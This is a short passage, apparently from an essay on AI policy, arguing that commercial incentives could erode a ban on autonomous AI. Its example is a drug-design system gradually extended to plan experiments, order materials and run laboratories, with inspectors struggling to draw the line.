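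The same incentives would also weaken the ban. A company with permission to sell AI for designing drugs would earn more if its system could also plan the experiments, then order the materials, then run the laboratory. Each addition would save lives, and an inspector might struggle to say which one went too far.
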